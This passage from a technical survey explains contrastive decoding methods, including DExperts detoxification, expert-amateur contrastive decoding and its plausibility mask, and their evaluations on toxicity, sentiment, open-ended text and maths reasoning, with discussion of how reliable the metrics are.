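A harmless word such as "lol" might have a probability of 0.001 under the base model and 0.01 under both comment models. With the matched pair, the ratio of expert to anti-expert is 1, so the word's weight doesn't change. With the anti-expert alone, the ratio of base to anti-expert is 0.1, and at β = 2 the word's weight falls to a hundredth of its original value. A matched expert therefore has to share the anti-expert's harmless patterns of word use so that they cancel out, but it doesn't have to be a model of good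 text.

The anti-expert-only formula also triples the base model's logits, which is the same as cubing its probabilities. This favours the most likely tokens even more and may explain why distinct-3 fell to 0.73.

In the human evaluation, three raters judged each of 960 pairs of continuations, drawn from 120 prompts. They found DExperts less toxic than each of the four other systems. The margin over plain GPT-2 was only 10 percentage points, and the raters found the two equally fluent. A small margin is to be expected because so few continuations are toxic that most pairs don't differ in toxicity.

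DExperts needs little data. After three minutes of fine-tuning on about 650 comments (less than 0.4% of the toxic set), it reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level, and more comments reduced it further. A moderator could therefore train an anti-expert to fit their own definition of harmful text.

The experts also worked on GPT-3 Ada, which the team could access only through OpenAI's API. The chance of a toxic continuation fell from 0.515 to 0.111, even though the API returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

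### Sentiment, and what stronger steering costs

For sentiment, the expert and anti-expert were each trained on fewer than 5,000 film reviews. The team took test prompts from general web text and sorted them by the sentiment of 25 GPT-2 Large continuations per prompt. A prompt was neutral if about half of its continuations were positive, and negative if none were. The table shows the results of steering towards positive text, with β = 3.2 for the full method and 2.0 for the anti-expert-only version.

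| System | Positive after neutral prompts | Positive after negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.28 |
| DExperts, large experts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.83 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.41 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.32 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.00 |

The positive expert did best on negative prompts, but it tended to turn every text into a film review. Subtracting a negative model without adding a positive one hardly worked on those prompts, because moving away from one sentiment doesn't reliably lead to its opposite. Avoiding toxicity doesn't have this problem, because almost any non-toxic text is acceptable.

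Reversing the sign of β steers text in the opposite direction. Only 3.8% of continuations of neutral prompts were then positive, and perplexity was almost unchanged. The same reversal would make a detoxifier generate abusive text, a risk that *DExperts* acknowledges.

These percentages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the classifier that counted positive texts was trained on the same collection of reviews as the experts. Human raters, who didn't rely on that classifier, preferred DExperts to GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and CTRL (a model trained to follow control codes) in 62% to 78% of comparisons when the task was to turn positive prompts negative. GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment, but its text was much less fluent and strayed further from the prompt.

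The team varied β between −3.4 and 3.4 and found a smooth trade-off, with stronger steering producing more of the wanted sentiment but higher perplexity. Beyond about 3.2, each further rise in perplexity brought a smaller gain in sentiment. The trade-off for toxicity looked much the same between 1.0 and 2.2. The right setting depends on the use, since an advertisement can be more cheerful than a chatbot.

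Strong steering can also override the meaning of the original text. In a small trial, the team attached the sentiment experts to a model that rewrites sentences, and it turned a complaint that the food was good but the staff were very rude into "A very nice restaurant". The experts received only the sentence being written, not the original, so the contrast term did nothing to preserve the original's content.

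### Can the scores be trusted?

Most of the evidence on toxicity comes from Perspective scores. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and concluded that it was never fit for such a central role. It scores short texts without their context, misses hate expressed without open insults, and gives high toxicity scores to posts that reclaim slurs or argue against hate. An early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. A language model could lower its toxicity score by avoiding the subject of minorities, which would also be harmful.

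The toxicity evaluation is also somewhat circular. Jigsaw ran Perspective, which scored the outputs, and also released the rated comments used to train the DExperts models, so the anti-expert and Perspective may reflect the same judgments of toxicity, including the same mistakes.

Jigsaw also retrained the classifier, and did not always announce it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts and found that the number of toxic prompts had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676, a fall of 46% (the paper gives 49%). It also rescored the published outputs of six systems. The average highest toxicity of UDDIA, a newer method, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although its texts had not changed. DExperts and GeDi largely kept their relative positions. The 2021 comparison between them is therefore more reliable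 than comparisons across papers, where the scores often come from different versions of the classifier.

No one will be able to repeat the exercise after 31 December 2026, the last day of service according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

The human evaluations are the best evidence against these doubts, and they show an effect in the same direction as the Perspective scores. But they are small, and the preference for DExperts over plain GPT-2 is much smaller than the fall from 0.520 to 0.128 measured with Perspective.

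Perplexity is also an unreliable measure of fluency here. DExperts' text had clearly higher perplexity under GPT-2 XL than GPT-2 Large's text did, yet people rated the two equally fluent. GeDi's perplexity was more than double that of plain GPT-2, but raters saw no loss of quality in Krause and colleagues' own test, which used greedy decoding and the same repetition penalty for every system.

The choice of scoring model can even reverse a fluency ranking. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) scored unsteered text from several models, first with a larger model from the same family as the one that wrote the text, and then with Qwen3-14B. Llama 3.1-8B looked more fluent than Qwen3-4B under the first method (3.54 versus 4.28, where lower is more fluent) and less fluent under the second (4.46 versus 4.09).

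Another objection is that the subtraction can remove harmless features along with toxic ones. The matched expert is the main defence against this, but it cancels only the features that the two training sets share. If toxic comments are more often about politics than non-toxic ones, for example, the contrast will also steer away from politics. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detoxification for LLM* that ordinary contrastive decoding suppresses too much useful information when a model rewrites toxic text. Their version penalises only the tokens that a toxic model scores highest relative to the base model. When the two models' predictions differ more, it penalises more tokens and applies a larger penalty.

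### How the methods compare in 2026

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) support the original result with a small replication in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*. They generated one continuation per prompt with GPT-2 Small, and DExperts reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to zero. On prompts from ToxiGen, a set of statements that express prejudice without open insults, 1.5% of the steered continuations were toxic.

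Surana and colleagues take the 1.5% as a sign that the method is weak against implicit hate. That is plausible, since the anti-expert had learned mostly from open abuse. But the number is hard to interpret because they did not run unsteered GPT-2 on the same prompts, and Perspective tends to miss implicit hate. They also added a repetition penalty, so the contrast was not the only change.

Newer methods reduced toxicity more than DExperts and GeDi in a harder test. Saglam and Kalogerias used 1,199 prompts chosen because they provoke toxic text, and generated three continuations of each with GPT-2 Large. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 63.9% without steering, 56.2% with DExperts and 25.0% with GeDi. RAD, which scores candidate tokens with a separately trained reward model, lowered the share to 6.6% at one of its middle settings, with lower perplexity than GeDi.

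Their own method, TIDE, reached 0.3%. It makes small changes to the vectors that represent the prompt until Perspective scores the result below 0.5. This gives TIDE an unfair advantage, because Perspective was also used to evaluate it. TIDE and RAD were nearly tied when scored with a different classifier, Detoxify, with average highest toxicity of 0.114 for TIDE and 0.121 for RAD at similar perplexity.

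The poor result for DExperts may be partly due to the low temperature. Saglam and Kalogerias used a temperature of 0.1, at which the model almost always picks its top token, while the 2021 experiment used 1.0. SASA, another method that adjusts token probabilities, had almost no effect at 0.1 but roughly halved the toxicity rate at 1.0. Saglam and Kalogerias did not test DExperts or GeDi at 1.0.

Shao and colleagues tested DExperts on larger models with ToxiGen prompts, generating 25 continuations per prompt and scoring them with Detoxify. The table shows the probability that at least one continuation was toxic, for kinds of prejudice that also appeared in their training data.

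| Base model | No steering | DExperts | UniDetox | HSPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

DExperts reduced toxicity in every model, but much less than in 2021, and its effect on perplexity varied widely. GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose only from 17.53 to 18.12, while Falcon-7B's rose from 10.72 to 28.19. Shao and colleagues' own method, HSPD, fine-tunes the base model on toxic text that another model has rewritten. It was the most effective method, but its output was also the least varied. GPT-2 XL's distinct-3 fell from 0.46 to 0.22 with HSPD and did not change with DExperts.

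None of these tests involved a chatbot with safety training, and even untreated models have become less toxic on ordinary prompts. On 23,679 prompts from BOLD, a set designed to reveal social bias, Llama 3.1-8B produced a toxic continuation for only 0.3% at the low temperature, which leaves little toxicity for a detoxifier to remove. DExperts is also hard to apply to a new model because the experts must share its vocabulary. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) identifies a shortage of good experts as the bottleneck for languages other than English. Later safety methods often avoid training experts by giving one model two opposite prompts.

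Contrastive decoding can also be used to prepare training data. UniDetox fine-tunes a model on text generated with contrastive decoding, and HSPD subtracts a small toxic model's predictions while rewriting the data. When Shao and colleagues rewrote the data with a prompt alone, GPT-2 XL's chance of a toxic continuation fell from 0.54 to 0.48. Adding the contrast lowered it to 0.26.

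## How does subtracting a small model improve the text of a large one?

An anti-expert has to learn from examples of the text to avoid. Insults and negative reviews are easy to find, but examples of general faults such as repetition and loss of focus are hard to collect. Li and colleagues instead used a small general model, since small models show these faults more often than large ones. Neither the small model nor the large one needs extra training.

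The large model is both expert and base, and the small one is the amateur. Each candidate token v receives the score:

score(v) = log p_expert(v) − log p_amateur(v)

A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the expert and the amateur assign to it. The score is high if the expert's probability is much higher than the amateur's, even if both are low. The token scores in a continuation add up to the log ratio for the whole text, which the method tries to maximise. Checking every possible continuation would take far too long, so Li and colleagues used a beam search that kept the five partial texts with the highest totals.

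In one published illustration, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii. The large model gives both names a high probability again, so greedy decoding repeats them. It gives "1961" a probability of only 0.1, but the small model gives "1961" a much lower probability, so contrastive decoding chooses it.

Li and colleagues also scored existing Wikipedia-style text. The contrast averaged 0.21 per token for repetitive text, 0.59 for sampled text and 0.62 for text written by people. Repetitive text has the lowest contrast even though it ranks first by probability alone. The small gap between sampled and human text suggests that the score detects repetition much better than it detects drift.

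"Contrastive Decoding: Open-ended Text Generation as Optimization" offers a second justification from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. The large expert model stands for a knowledgeable speaker, and the small amateur model for a less informed listener. A good speaker says things that are likely to be true but that the listener could not have guessed.

### Why the score needs a mask

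The score subtracts the amateur's log-probability without scaling it down. This corresponds to λ = 1 in the dialogue formula, a setting the chatbot researchers avoided because subtracting a general language model also rewards bad grammar. The amateur has learned a good deal of correct English, and penalising all of it causes two kinds of failure.

One problem is that a nonsensical token can outscore sensible ones. In the Honolulu example, the expert gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the amateur gives it 8 in 100 trillion. Both probabilities are tiny, but the expert's is tens of thousands of times larger, so the token scores 10.6, well above "1961" and "Hawaii".

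Subtraction can also make obviously correct tokens lose. After "unic", the first half of "unicorn", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. Because the two probabilities are nearly equal, "orn" scores only 0.0006. Almost any bad continuation would beat that score if the large model gave it a slightly higher probability than the small model did.

The plausibility mask repairs both failures. It keeps a token only if:

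p_expert(v) ≥ α × (the highest probability the expert gives any token)

All other tokens get a score of minus infinity. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1 throughout, so a token has to be at least a tenth as likely as the expert's top choice. "NetMessage" falls far below this threshold. After "unic", the cut-off is 0.099 and all the alternatives together have a probability of about 0.01, so "orn" is the only token left and is chosen whatever its score.

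The cut-off rises with the expert's confidence. If the top token has a probability of 0.5, at most 11 tokens can pass, including the top one; if it has 0.02, up to 491 can. If it has more than about 0.91, only the top token passes, because the other tokens together have less than a tenth of its probability, and the contrast has no effect. The mask is meant to do this in easy cases like "unicorn", but it also means that the contrast cannot interrupt a loop once the expert gives the next repeated token a probability that high.

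*DExperts* solved the same problem by using nucleus sampling to remove unlikely tokens before adding its contrast. The mask can also be used as a sampling method without a second model. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) proposes this kind of relative cut-off, called min-p, to balance coherence and variety. A later section covers how much of the benefit of contrastive decoding comes from the mask alone.

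### A worked example

Suppose the text so far is "Marie was born in Paris and grew up in" and four possible next tokens have the probabilities below. The remaining probability is spread over tokens that the mask would remove. The softer score in the last column gives the amateur less weight.

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Original score | Softer score (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.34 | −0.86 |
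| "France" | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.31 | −1.05 |
| "Montmartre" | 0.15 | 0.03 | 1.61 | −1.09 |
| "toolbar" | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | −3.45 |

Without the mask, "toolbar" has the highest original score, because its probability under the expert is 1,000 times its probability under the amateur. With α = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, which removes "toolbar" and keeps the other three. "Montmartre" then has the highest score, because it is five times as likely under the expert as under the amateur. "Paris" has the lowest score of the three, although the expert gives it the highest probability, because the amateur gives it an even higher one.

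Once a token has passed the mask, the original score gives it no further credit for being the expert's favourite. Only the ratio counts. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a softer version that does give such credit:

score(v) = (1 + β) × expert logit(v) − β × amateur logit(v)

This is the general contrast formula with the expert as its own base, as in the anti-expert-only version of *DExperts*. The expert's weight, 1 + β, and the amateur's weight, −β, add up to 1, so the scores stay on roughly the same scale as ordinary logits. Raising β therefore increases the amateur's influence without also effectively changing the temperature.

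The table uses log-probabilities in place of logits, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The expert's log-probability for "Paris" is 1.20 higher than for "Montmartre". The contrast is 1.95 higher for "Montmartre", but at β = 0.5 only half of that difference counts, so "Paris" stays ahead. "Montmartre" would overtake it at a β of about 0.62. With the softer score, "toolbar" also loses at β = 0.5 without a mask, but above about 0.95 it would win here too, so O'Brien and Lewis keep the mask.

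As β grows, the expert's extra weight matters less compared with the contrast. O'Brien and Lewis show that in the limit the choice depends only on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, as in the original method. They developed the softer score for reasoning problems, which the next section covers.

### News, Wikipedia and stories

Li and colleagues tested the original method on passages from Wikinews, Wikipedia and a collection of books. Each prompt was the first 32 words of a passage, and the models wrote 256 more tokens. GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) was paired with GPT-2 Small as the amateur, and OPT-13B, which Meta released in 2022, was paired with OPT-125M, about a hundredth of its size. The table lists scores for nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 first, then for contrastive decoding. Diversity is the combined distinct-n score, and coherence is the embedding score.

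| Expert and type of text | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, news | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.60 / 0.69 |
| GPT-2 XL, Wikipedia | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.57 / 0.69 |
| GPT-2 XL, stories | 0.94 / 0.83 | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.46 / 0.64 |
| OPT-13B, news | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.62 / 0.69 |
| OPT-13B, Wikipedia | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.55 / 0.69 |
| OPT-13B, stories | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.48 / 0.62 |

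Contrastive decoding had higher MAUVE and coherence than nucleus sampling in all six settings. On Wikipedia with OPT-13B, its coherence was 0.69 against 0.55, and diversity was nearly equal. (The paper's appendix gives 0.58 for nucleus sampling in this setting. The main results seem to have swapped nucleus with another sampling method, but the lead is large either way.) Greedy decoding from OPT-13B scored only 0.03 for diversity on the same prompts, so the contrast removed almost all the repetition that normally comes with searching for high-scoring text.

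Contrastive decoding was weakest on stories, where diversity fell from 0.94 to 0.83 with GPT-2 XL. The drop was smaller with OPT-13B, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the method would keep improving with larger expert models.

For the human evaluation, about 20 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualifying round compared pairs of continuations. The table shows the share of comparisons that contrastive decoding and nucleus sampling each won. The rest were ties.

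| Expert and type of text | More coherent | More fluent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, news | 70.8% / 25.0% | 58.3% / 29.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, Wikipedia | 71.4% / 20.2% | 54.8% / 36.9% |
| GPT-2 XL, stories | 63.6% / 31.8% | 40.4% / 49.0% |
| OPT-13B, news | 58.5% / 19.5% | 51.8% / 35.9% |
| OPT-13B, Wikipedia | 55.6% / 24.2% | 41.9% / 38.4% |
| OPT-13B, stories | 61.6% / 28.3% | 44.9% / 25.8% |

On average, the judges chose contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. The coherence result is solid, but the fluency result is much weaker. The paper's strict test requires a method to win significantly more than half of all comparisons, and for fluency only the GPT-2 XL news result passed. For GPT-2 XL's stories, the judges found the nucleus samples more fluent. The margins were larger against typical decoding, which samples tokens that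 are about as surprising as the average next token under the model's predictions. The judges chose contrastive decoding 6.4 times as often as typical decoding for coherence and 3.5 times as often for fluency.

A text that is coherent in this sense stays on the subject but may still be illogical. Given a prompt about a hangar, OPT-13B with contrastive decoding wrote a tidy description of doors, dimensions and aircraft, but it said, nonsensically, that the aircraft were parked nose to tail "to prevent them colliding in flight". On the same prompt, GPT-2 XL with nucleus sampling broke down into a list of gun turrets, bunk rooms and a laundry arcade, which helps explain why judges preferred the contrastive style.

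### Which parts of the method matter

Li and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia prompts:

| Version | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Sampling instead of beam search | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Amateur sees the whole prompt | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Amateur trained on the expert's repetitive output | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
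| No plausibility mask | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The mask is indispensable. Without it the text was gibberish with a perplexity of about 200,000. It still had a perfect diversity score.

Sampling from the contrastive scores worked less well than searching for the highest total. Sampling normally makes text more varied, but here it reduced diversity. Repetitive tokens tend to have low contrast, so a search avoids them, whereas sampling still picks one occasionally. Human judges also preferred the search version more often, by 53.5% to 42.4% for coherence and 43.4% to 23.2% for fluency.

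The third row changes what the main results mean, because the amateur in those experiments was given only the last token of the prompt, plus whatever the expert had generated since. The expert therefore differed from the amateur in two ways: it was larger, and it had the full prompt. MMI is based on the second difference. Li and colleagues point out that using one model in both roles and hiding the context from the amateur gives exactly the MMI score.

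When the amateur was given the whole prompt, coherence fell from 0.69 to 0.60, close to the scores for nucleus sampling (0.57) and top-k sampling (0.61) on the same prompts. By this measure, most of the gain on Wikipedia came from hiding the prompt from the amateur, not from the difference in size. But people saw little difference, finding the full method more coherent in 42.4% of pairs and the version with the whole prompt more coherent in 40.4%. The contrast between the small and large models may improve coherence in ways the automatic score doesn't capture, the score may exaggerate the benefit of hiding the prompt, or both.

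### What makes a good amateur

Within the GPT-2 and OPT families, the best results came from pairing the largest expert with the smallest amateur. Using the same model in both roles produced highly repetitive text because there was little to contrast. Using an amateur larger than the expert made the text worse.

The small model can be too weak. Li and colleagues also tried a trigram model, which predicts each token from the two before it using counts, and MAUVE dropped to 0.73. The amateur needs to make the same kinds of errors as the expert, only more often, but a trigram model makes so many errors of its own that its preferences are a poor guide to where GPT-2 XL goes wrong.

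That suggests building an amateur for the purpose. Li and colleagues used beam search to generate very repetitive text from the expert, then tuned a GPT-2 model to imitate it. They tuned only a soft prompt, a sequence of ten vectors placed before the text in the model's input. On stories, where the ordinary amateur had done worst, the tuned amateur raised diversity from 0.83 to 0.91 but lowered MAUVE from 0.94 to 0.90. Judges preferred the resulting Wikipedia text to nucleus samples by 74.2% to 17.7% for coherence, only slightly more than with GPT-2 Small as the amateur, so an untuned small model is nearly as good as a tuned one.

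The two models can come from different developers, but they need the same vocabulary. GPT-J and GPT-2 come from different organisations but split text into tokens the same way, and GPT-J reached a MAUVE score of 0.93 with GPT-2 Small as its amateur.

The effect also depends on the amateur's temperature, τ. Raising it flattens the amateur's distribution until every token has the same probability. Subtracting the amateur then changes nothing, and the search again favours the most likely text, which tends to be repetitive. Lowering the temperature gives more probability to the amateur's most likely tokens and so increases the penalty on them. Li and colleagues found that values from 0.5 to 1.0 worked reliably, and used 0.5 for GPT-2 and 1.0 for OPT.

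Dividing the amateur's logits by a temperature τ has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying its log-probabilities by 1/τ. The GPT-2 experiments used τ = 0.5, so they gave the amateur a weight of 2. The softer score reduces the amateur's weight instead, ranking tokens as the original score would with τ = (1 + β) / β, which is 3 when β = 0.5. This is a much weaker contrast than any that Li and colleagues recommend for open-ended writing.

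An amateur can also be an earlier version of the expert, saved partway through training. Li and colleagues suggested this as future work, and *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) tried it, along with smaller models and a copy of the expert with some of its internal connections randomly switched off. To produce training data, a model of about 100 million parameters generated 100 million tokens, and new models then trained on a mixture of 30% generated and 70% original text.

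Training new models on generated text is a useful test of the text's quality because it relies on neither MAUVE nor human taste. Both contrastive text and ordinary samples helped the new models. Contrastive text helped more on tasks that require some reasoning, such as keeping track of objects as they move around in a story, while ordinary samples helped more on grammar. One possible reason is that the contrast plays down simple patterns that weak models already predict well, including much of grammar.

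### Summarisation

The method failed when Li and colleagues applied it to summarisation. Their amateur was a small version of BART (a model that rewrites one text as another) that they fine-tuned on summarisation data. The summaries scored lower than those from plain beam search on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

Their explanation is that the most probable summary under either model is usually a good one. A token that the small model gives a high probability is often a repetition in open-ended writing, but in a summary it is more often the right word, because the source text largely determines what comes next.

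The softer score avoids the damage but brings little benefit. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Meta's Llama 2 7B (2023), with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama as the amateur. On two sets of news articles, ROUGE was 27.4 and 23.7, compared with 27.2 and 23.4 for greedy decoding.

### Contrastive search and later tests

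Li and colleagues asked people to compare their method only with sampling. Su and Xu compared it with contrastive search, another method that searches for a high-scoring text. Contrastive search needs only one model. It takes the model's five or six likeliest tokens and scores each one:

score(v) = (1 − w) × p(v) − w × (similarity of v to the most similar earlier token)

The similarity is the cosine between the model's internal vectors for the tokens, and w was 0.6. The penalty lowers a token's score if it resembles one already in the text, so it targets repetition directly, while subtracting an amateur model can do so only indirectly. Both methods used GPT-2 XL, and Su and Xu took the contrastive decoding texts from Li and colleagues' published outputs.

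| Type of text | People preferred search / decoding | MAUVE for search / decoding |
|---|---|---|
| News | 68.5% / 29.5% | 84.1 / 92.2 |
| Wikipedia | 65.0% / 33.0% | 78.0 / 91.5 |
| Stories | 67.0% / 32.0% | 84.7 / 93.2 |

People preferred contrastive search to contrastive decoding by about two to one for every type of text, but contrastive decoding had the higher MAUVE score every time. The automatic coherence scores also conflict. Li and colleagues had measured coherence by similarity of meaning and found contrastive decoding more coherent on Wikipedia, at 0.69 to 0.59. Su and Xu instead used the average log-probability under OPT-2.7B, which favours predictable text, and contrastive search scored higher, at −1.56 to −2.19.

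The sample texts support the graders' judgments. In one Wikipedia continuation about the Korean War, contrastive decoding repeated "company" and "platoon", then ended in a long run of "company" alone. In a story, it produced a string of "I. I. I." Such repetition would be expected if the expert gave the repeated text such a high probability that the mask excluded every alternative. These breakdowns cannot be typical, since average diversity was 0.88 on Wikipedia and 0.86 on stories, but a reader who sees one will prefer the other text.

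Su and Xu concluded that researchers should judge open-ended text by the balance between diversity and coherence rather than by MAUVE. Later evidence supports only the diversity half of this. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 250 continuations by Qwen2.5-7B. Texts got better ratings when their diversity developed much as it does in human writing, with a correlation of 0.54. For coherence, again measured as log-probability under OPT-2.7B, the correlation was only 0.15. The two raters agreed only moderately, and contrastive decoding was not among the methods tested, so the study is better evidence about the measures than about which method is better.

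The results of Shi and colleagues are less favourable to contrastive decoding, even on MAUVE. They tuned each method's settings separately for each dataset. These are the scores for Llama 2 7B before any chat training:

| Method | News | Wikipedia | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 40 | 23 | 13 |
| Contrastive decoding | 85 | 86 | 73 |
| Contrastive search | 97 | 93 | 88 |
| Nucleus sampling | 95 | 97 | 96 |

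Contrastive decoding was far better than greedy decoding but clearly worse than nucleus sampling, which it had beaten in all six 2022 settings. A weaker contrast is a likely cause of this reversal. Shi and colleagues used the softer score with β from 0.1 to 0.9, which corresponds to amateur temperatures from 11 down to about 2. High amateur temperatures had made the text repetitive again in the GPT-2 and OPT experiments. TinyLlama is also about a sixth the size of Llama 2 7B, whereas OPT-125M was about a hundredth the size of OPT-13B.

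The size of the gap between expert and amateur seems to matter. With the same amateur, contrastive decoding scored 95 on news for both the 13-billion and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, while nucleus sampling scored 98 for the smaller model and 93 for the larger. This fits Li and colleagues' prediction that larger experts would benefit more, although Shi and colleagues ran the larger models on only one of the three kinds of open-ended text.

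Chat training made the choice of method less important. Llama 2 7B Chat repeated itself much less than the untuned model, so greedy decoding scored 58 on news, 78 on Wikipedia and 81 on books. Contrastive decoding scored 74, 85 and 96, and nucleus sampling scored 77, 81 and 92. In a separate test of instruction following, contrastive decoding did best of the 14 methods. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 81.2% of the time, compared with 76.4% for greedy decoding and 78.0% for nucleus sampling. Repetition can't explain much of that gain, so the contrast may help tuned models in some other way.

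### More than one amateur

A single small model may not share all of the expert's faults. Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela (2025), in *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation*, therefore subtract several amateurs at once, such as small general models, models trained on informal text and simple counts of word sequences. They propose two scores:

- Mean penalty: log p_expert(v) − w × (average of the amateurs' log-probabilities for v)
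- Consensus penalty: log p_expert(v) − w × (share of amateurs that rank v among their top choices)

The mean penalty is the ordinary contrast, computed with the average of the amateurs' predictions. The consensus penalty depends only on how many amateurs rank a word near the top, not on the exact probabilities, so one badly calibrated amateur cannot dominate. For example, if two of three amateurs rank "obviously" near the top, its score drops by two thirds of w.

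Sen and colleagues report that, on news, using several amateurs instead of one raised diversity from 0.65 to 0.69 and coherence from 0.52 to 0.57. Two amateurs were better than one, three were slightly better than two, and the gains levelled off after that. Judges found the text produced with several amateurs more coherent than text from ordinary contrastive decoding in 57.6% of comparisons, but more fluent in only 49.1%.

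These gains are hard to trust. Sen and colleagues describe the same models, prompts and measures as the 2022 experiments, yet their scores for ordinary contrastive decoding are far lower than the 0.92 for diversity and 0.69 for coherence that Li and colleagues obtained with GPT-2 XL on news. They also give w as 0.1, a weight at which even a unanimous vote lowers a token's probability by only about 10% relative to the others. That rarely matters unless tokens are nearly tied. Li and colleagues used 0.1 for the mask's cut-off, so Sen and colleagues may have confused the two settings.

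The most useful result is that changing the amateur, the small model being subtracted, can make the text more formal. Replacing one of three standard amateurs with a model trained on informal text raised a formality score for Wikipedia continuations from 0.74 to 0.81, and using a model trained on toxic text instead raised it to 0.83. Diversity and coherence fell by at most 0.03. An amateur chosen this way is an anti-expert, a model of the kind of text to avoid. There is no matching expert to offset it, so subtracting it can also suppress harmless features of its training text.

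## Where does subtracting a small model help, where does it hurt, and why?

Passing over the likeliest token does little harm in open-ended writing, which has many good continuations. It is riskier in a maths problem, which usually has one right answer, because the likeliest token is often part of that answer. In 2023, O'Brien and Lewis tested the subtraction on such problems using LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released that year without chat training. The experts had 7 to 65 billion parameters, and the amateur, trained on the same data, had 1.5 billion. O'Brien and Lewis used their softer score with an α of 0.1, greedy decoding and, in most tests, a β of 0.5.

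### Gains on word problems

The main test was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each prompt contained eight solved problems with the reasoning written out, which led the model to write its own steps before answering. The table shows the percentage of problems each expert solved.

| Contrast strength | 7B expert | 13B expert | 30B expert | 65B expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
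| β = 0.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| β = 0.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| β = 1 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

Strong contrast hurt only the largest expert, which was the furthest in size from the amateur. It gained 6.7 points at β = 0.25 but lost 6.4 points at β = 1. The smaller experts did best at β = 0.5, and even at β = 1 they solved at least as many problems as without the contrast.

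At the time, 57.7 was higher than the published scores of GPT-3.5 (57.1), Llama 2 (56.8) and Google's PaLM-540B (56.5). The ranking means little, because the lead over GPT-3.5 is only 0.6 points and 57.7 is the best of four settings on the same problems. The gain over plain LLaMA is much larger.

Results on other maths problems were more uneven. The scores below are for β = 0.5, before and after adding the contrast.

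| Problem set | 30B expert | 65B expert |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 23.8 → 29.8 | 33.3 → 36.9 |
| ASDiv | 60.1 → 62.5 | 67.2 → 71.9 |
| GSM8K | 35.3 → 43.1 | 51.0 → 56.8 |
| MATH | 6.9 → 8.1 | 10.6 → 10.3 |
| SVAMP | 55.9 → 59.3 | 69.1 → 67.8 |
| Average | 36.4 → 40.6 | 46.2 → 48.7 |

(The GSM8K scores for the 30B expert differ slightly from those in the first table, and they imply a gain of 7.8 points where the paper prints 8.1. For the 13B expert the gain is 5.3, not 5.5.)

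Contrastive decoding hardly changed scores on MATH, a much harder set of problems. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the contrast amplifies what the expert has learned better than the amateur has, so it can't help with problems that are beyond both. Consistent with this, when they removed the written-out reasoning from the GSM8K prompts, the 65B model solved only 13.5% of the problems, and the contrast brought no consistent improvement.

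Contrastive decoding still helped when combined with self-consistency, a stronger method in which the model samples several solutions to each problem and gives the most common answer. With 20 samples per problem, the 65B expert solved 68.0% of GSM8K without the contrast and 74.0% with it. There was less evidence of a gain outside the LLaMA family. FLAN-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model already trained on GSM8K, improved from 16.4% to 17.4% with an 80-million-parameter amateur.

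### Small gains in common sense and losses in recall

A contrast can also rank answers that someone else has written. In multiple-choice tests, the model scores every option and picks the one with the highest score, so it generates no text of its own. The 65B expert scored as follows:

| Test | No contrast | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.1 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
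| ARC-Easy | 79.1 | 79.0 | 76.9 |
| BoolQ | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
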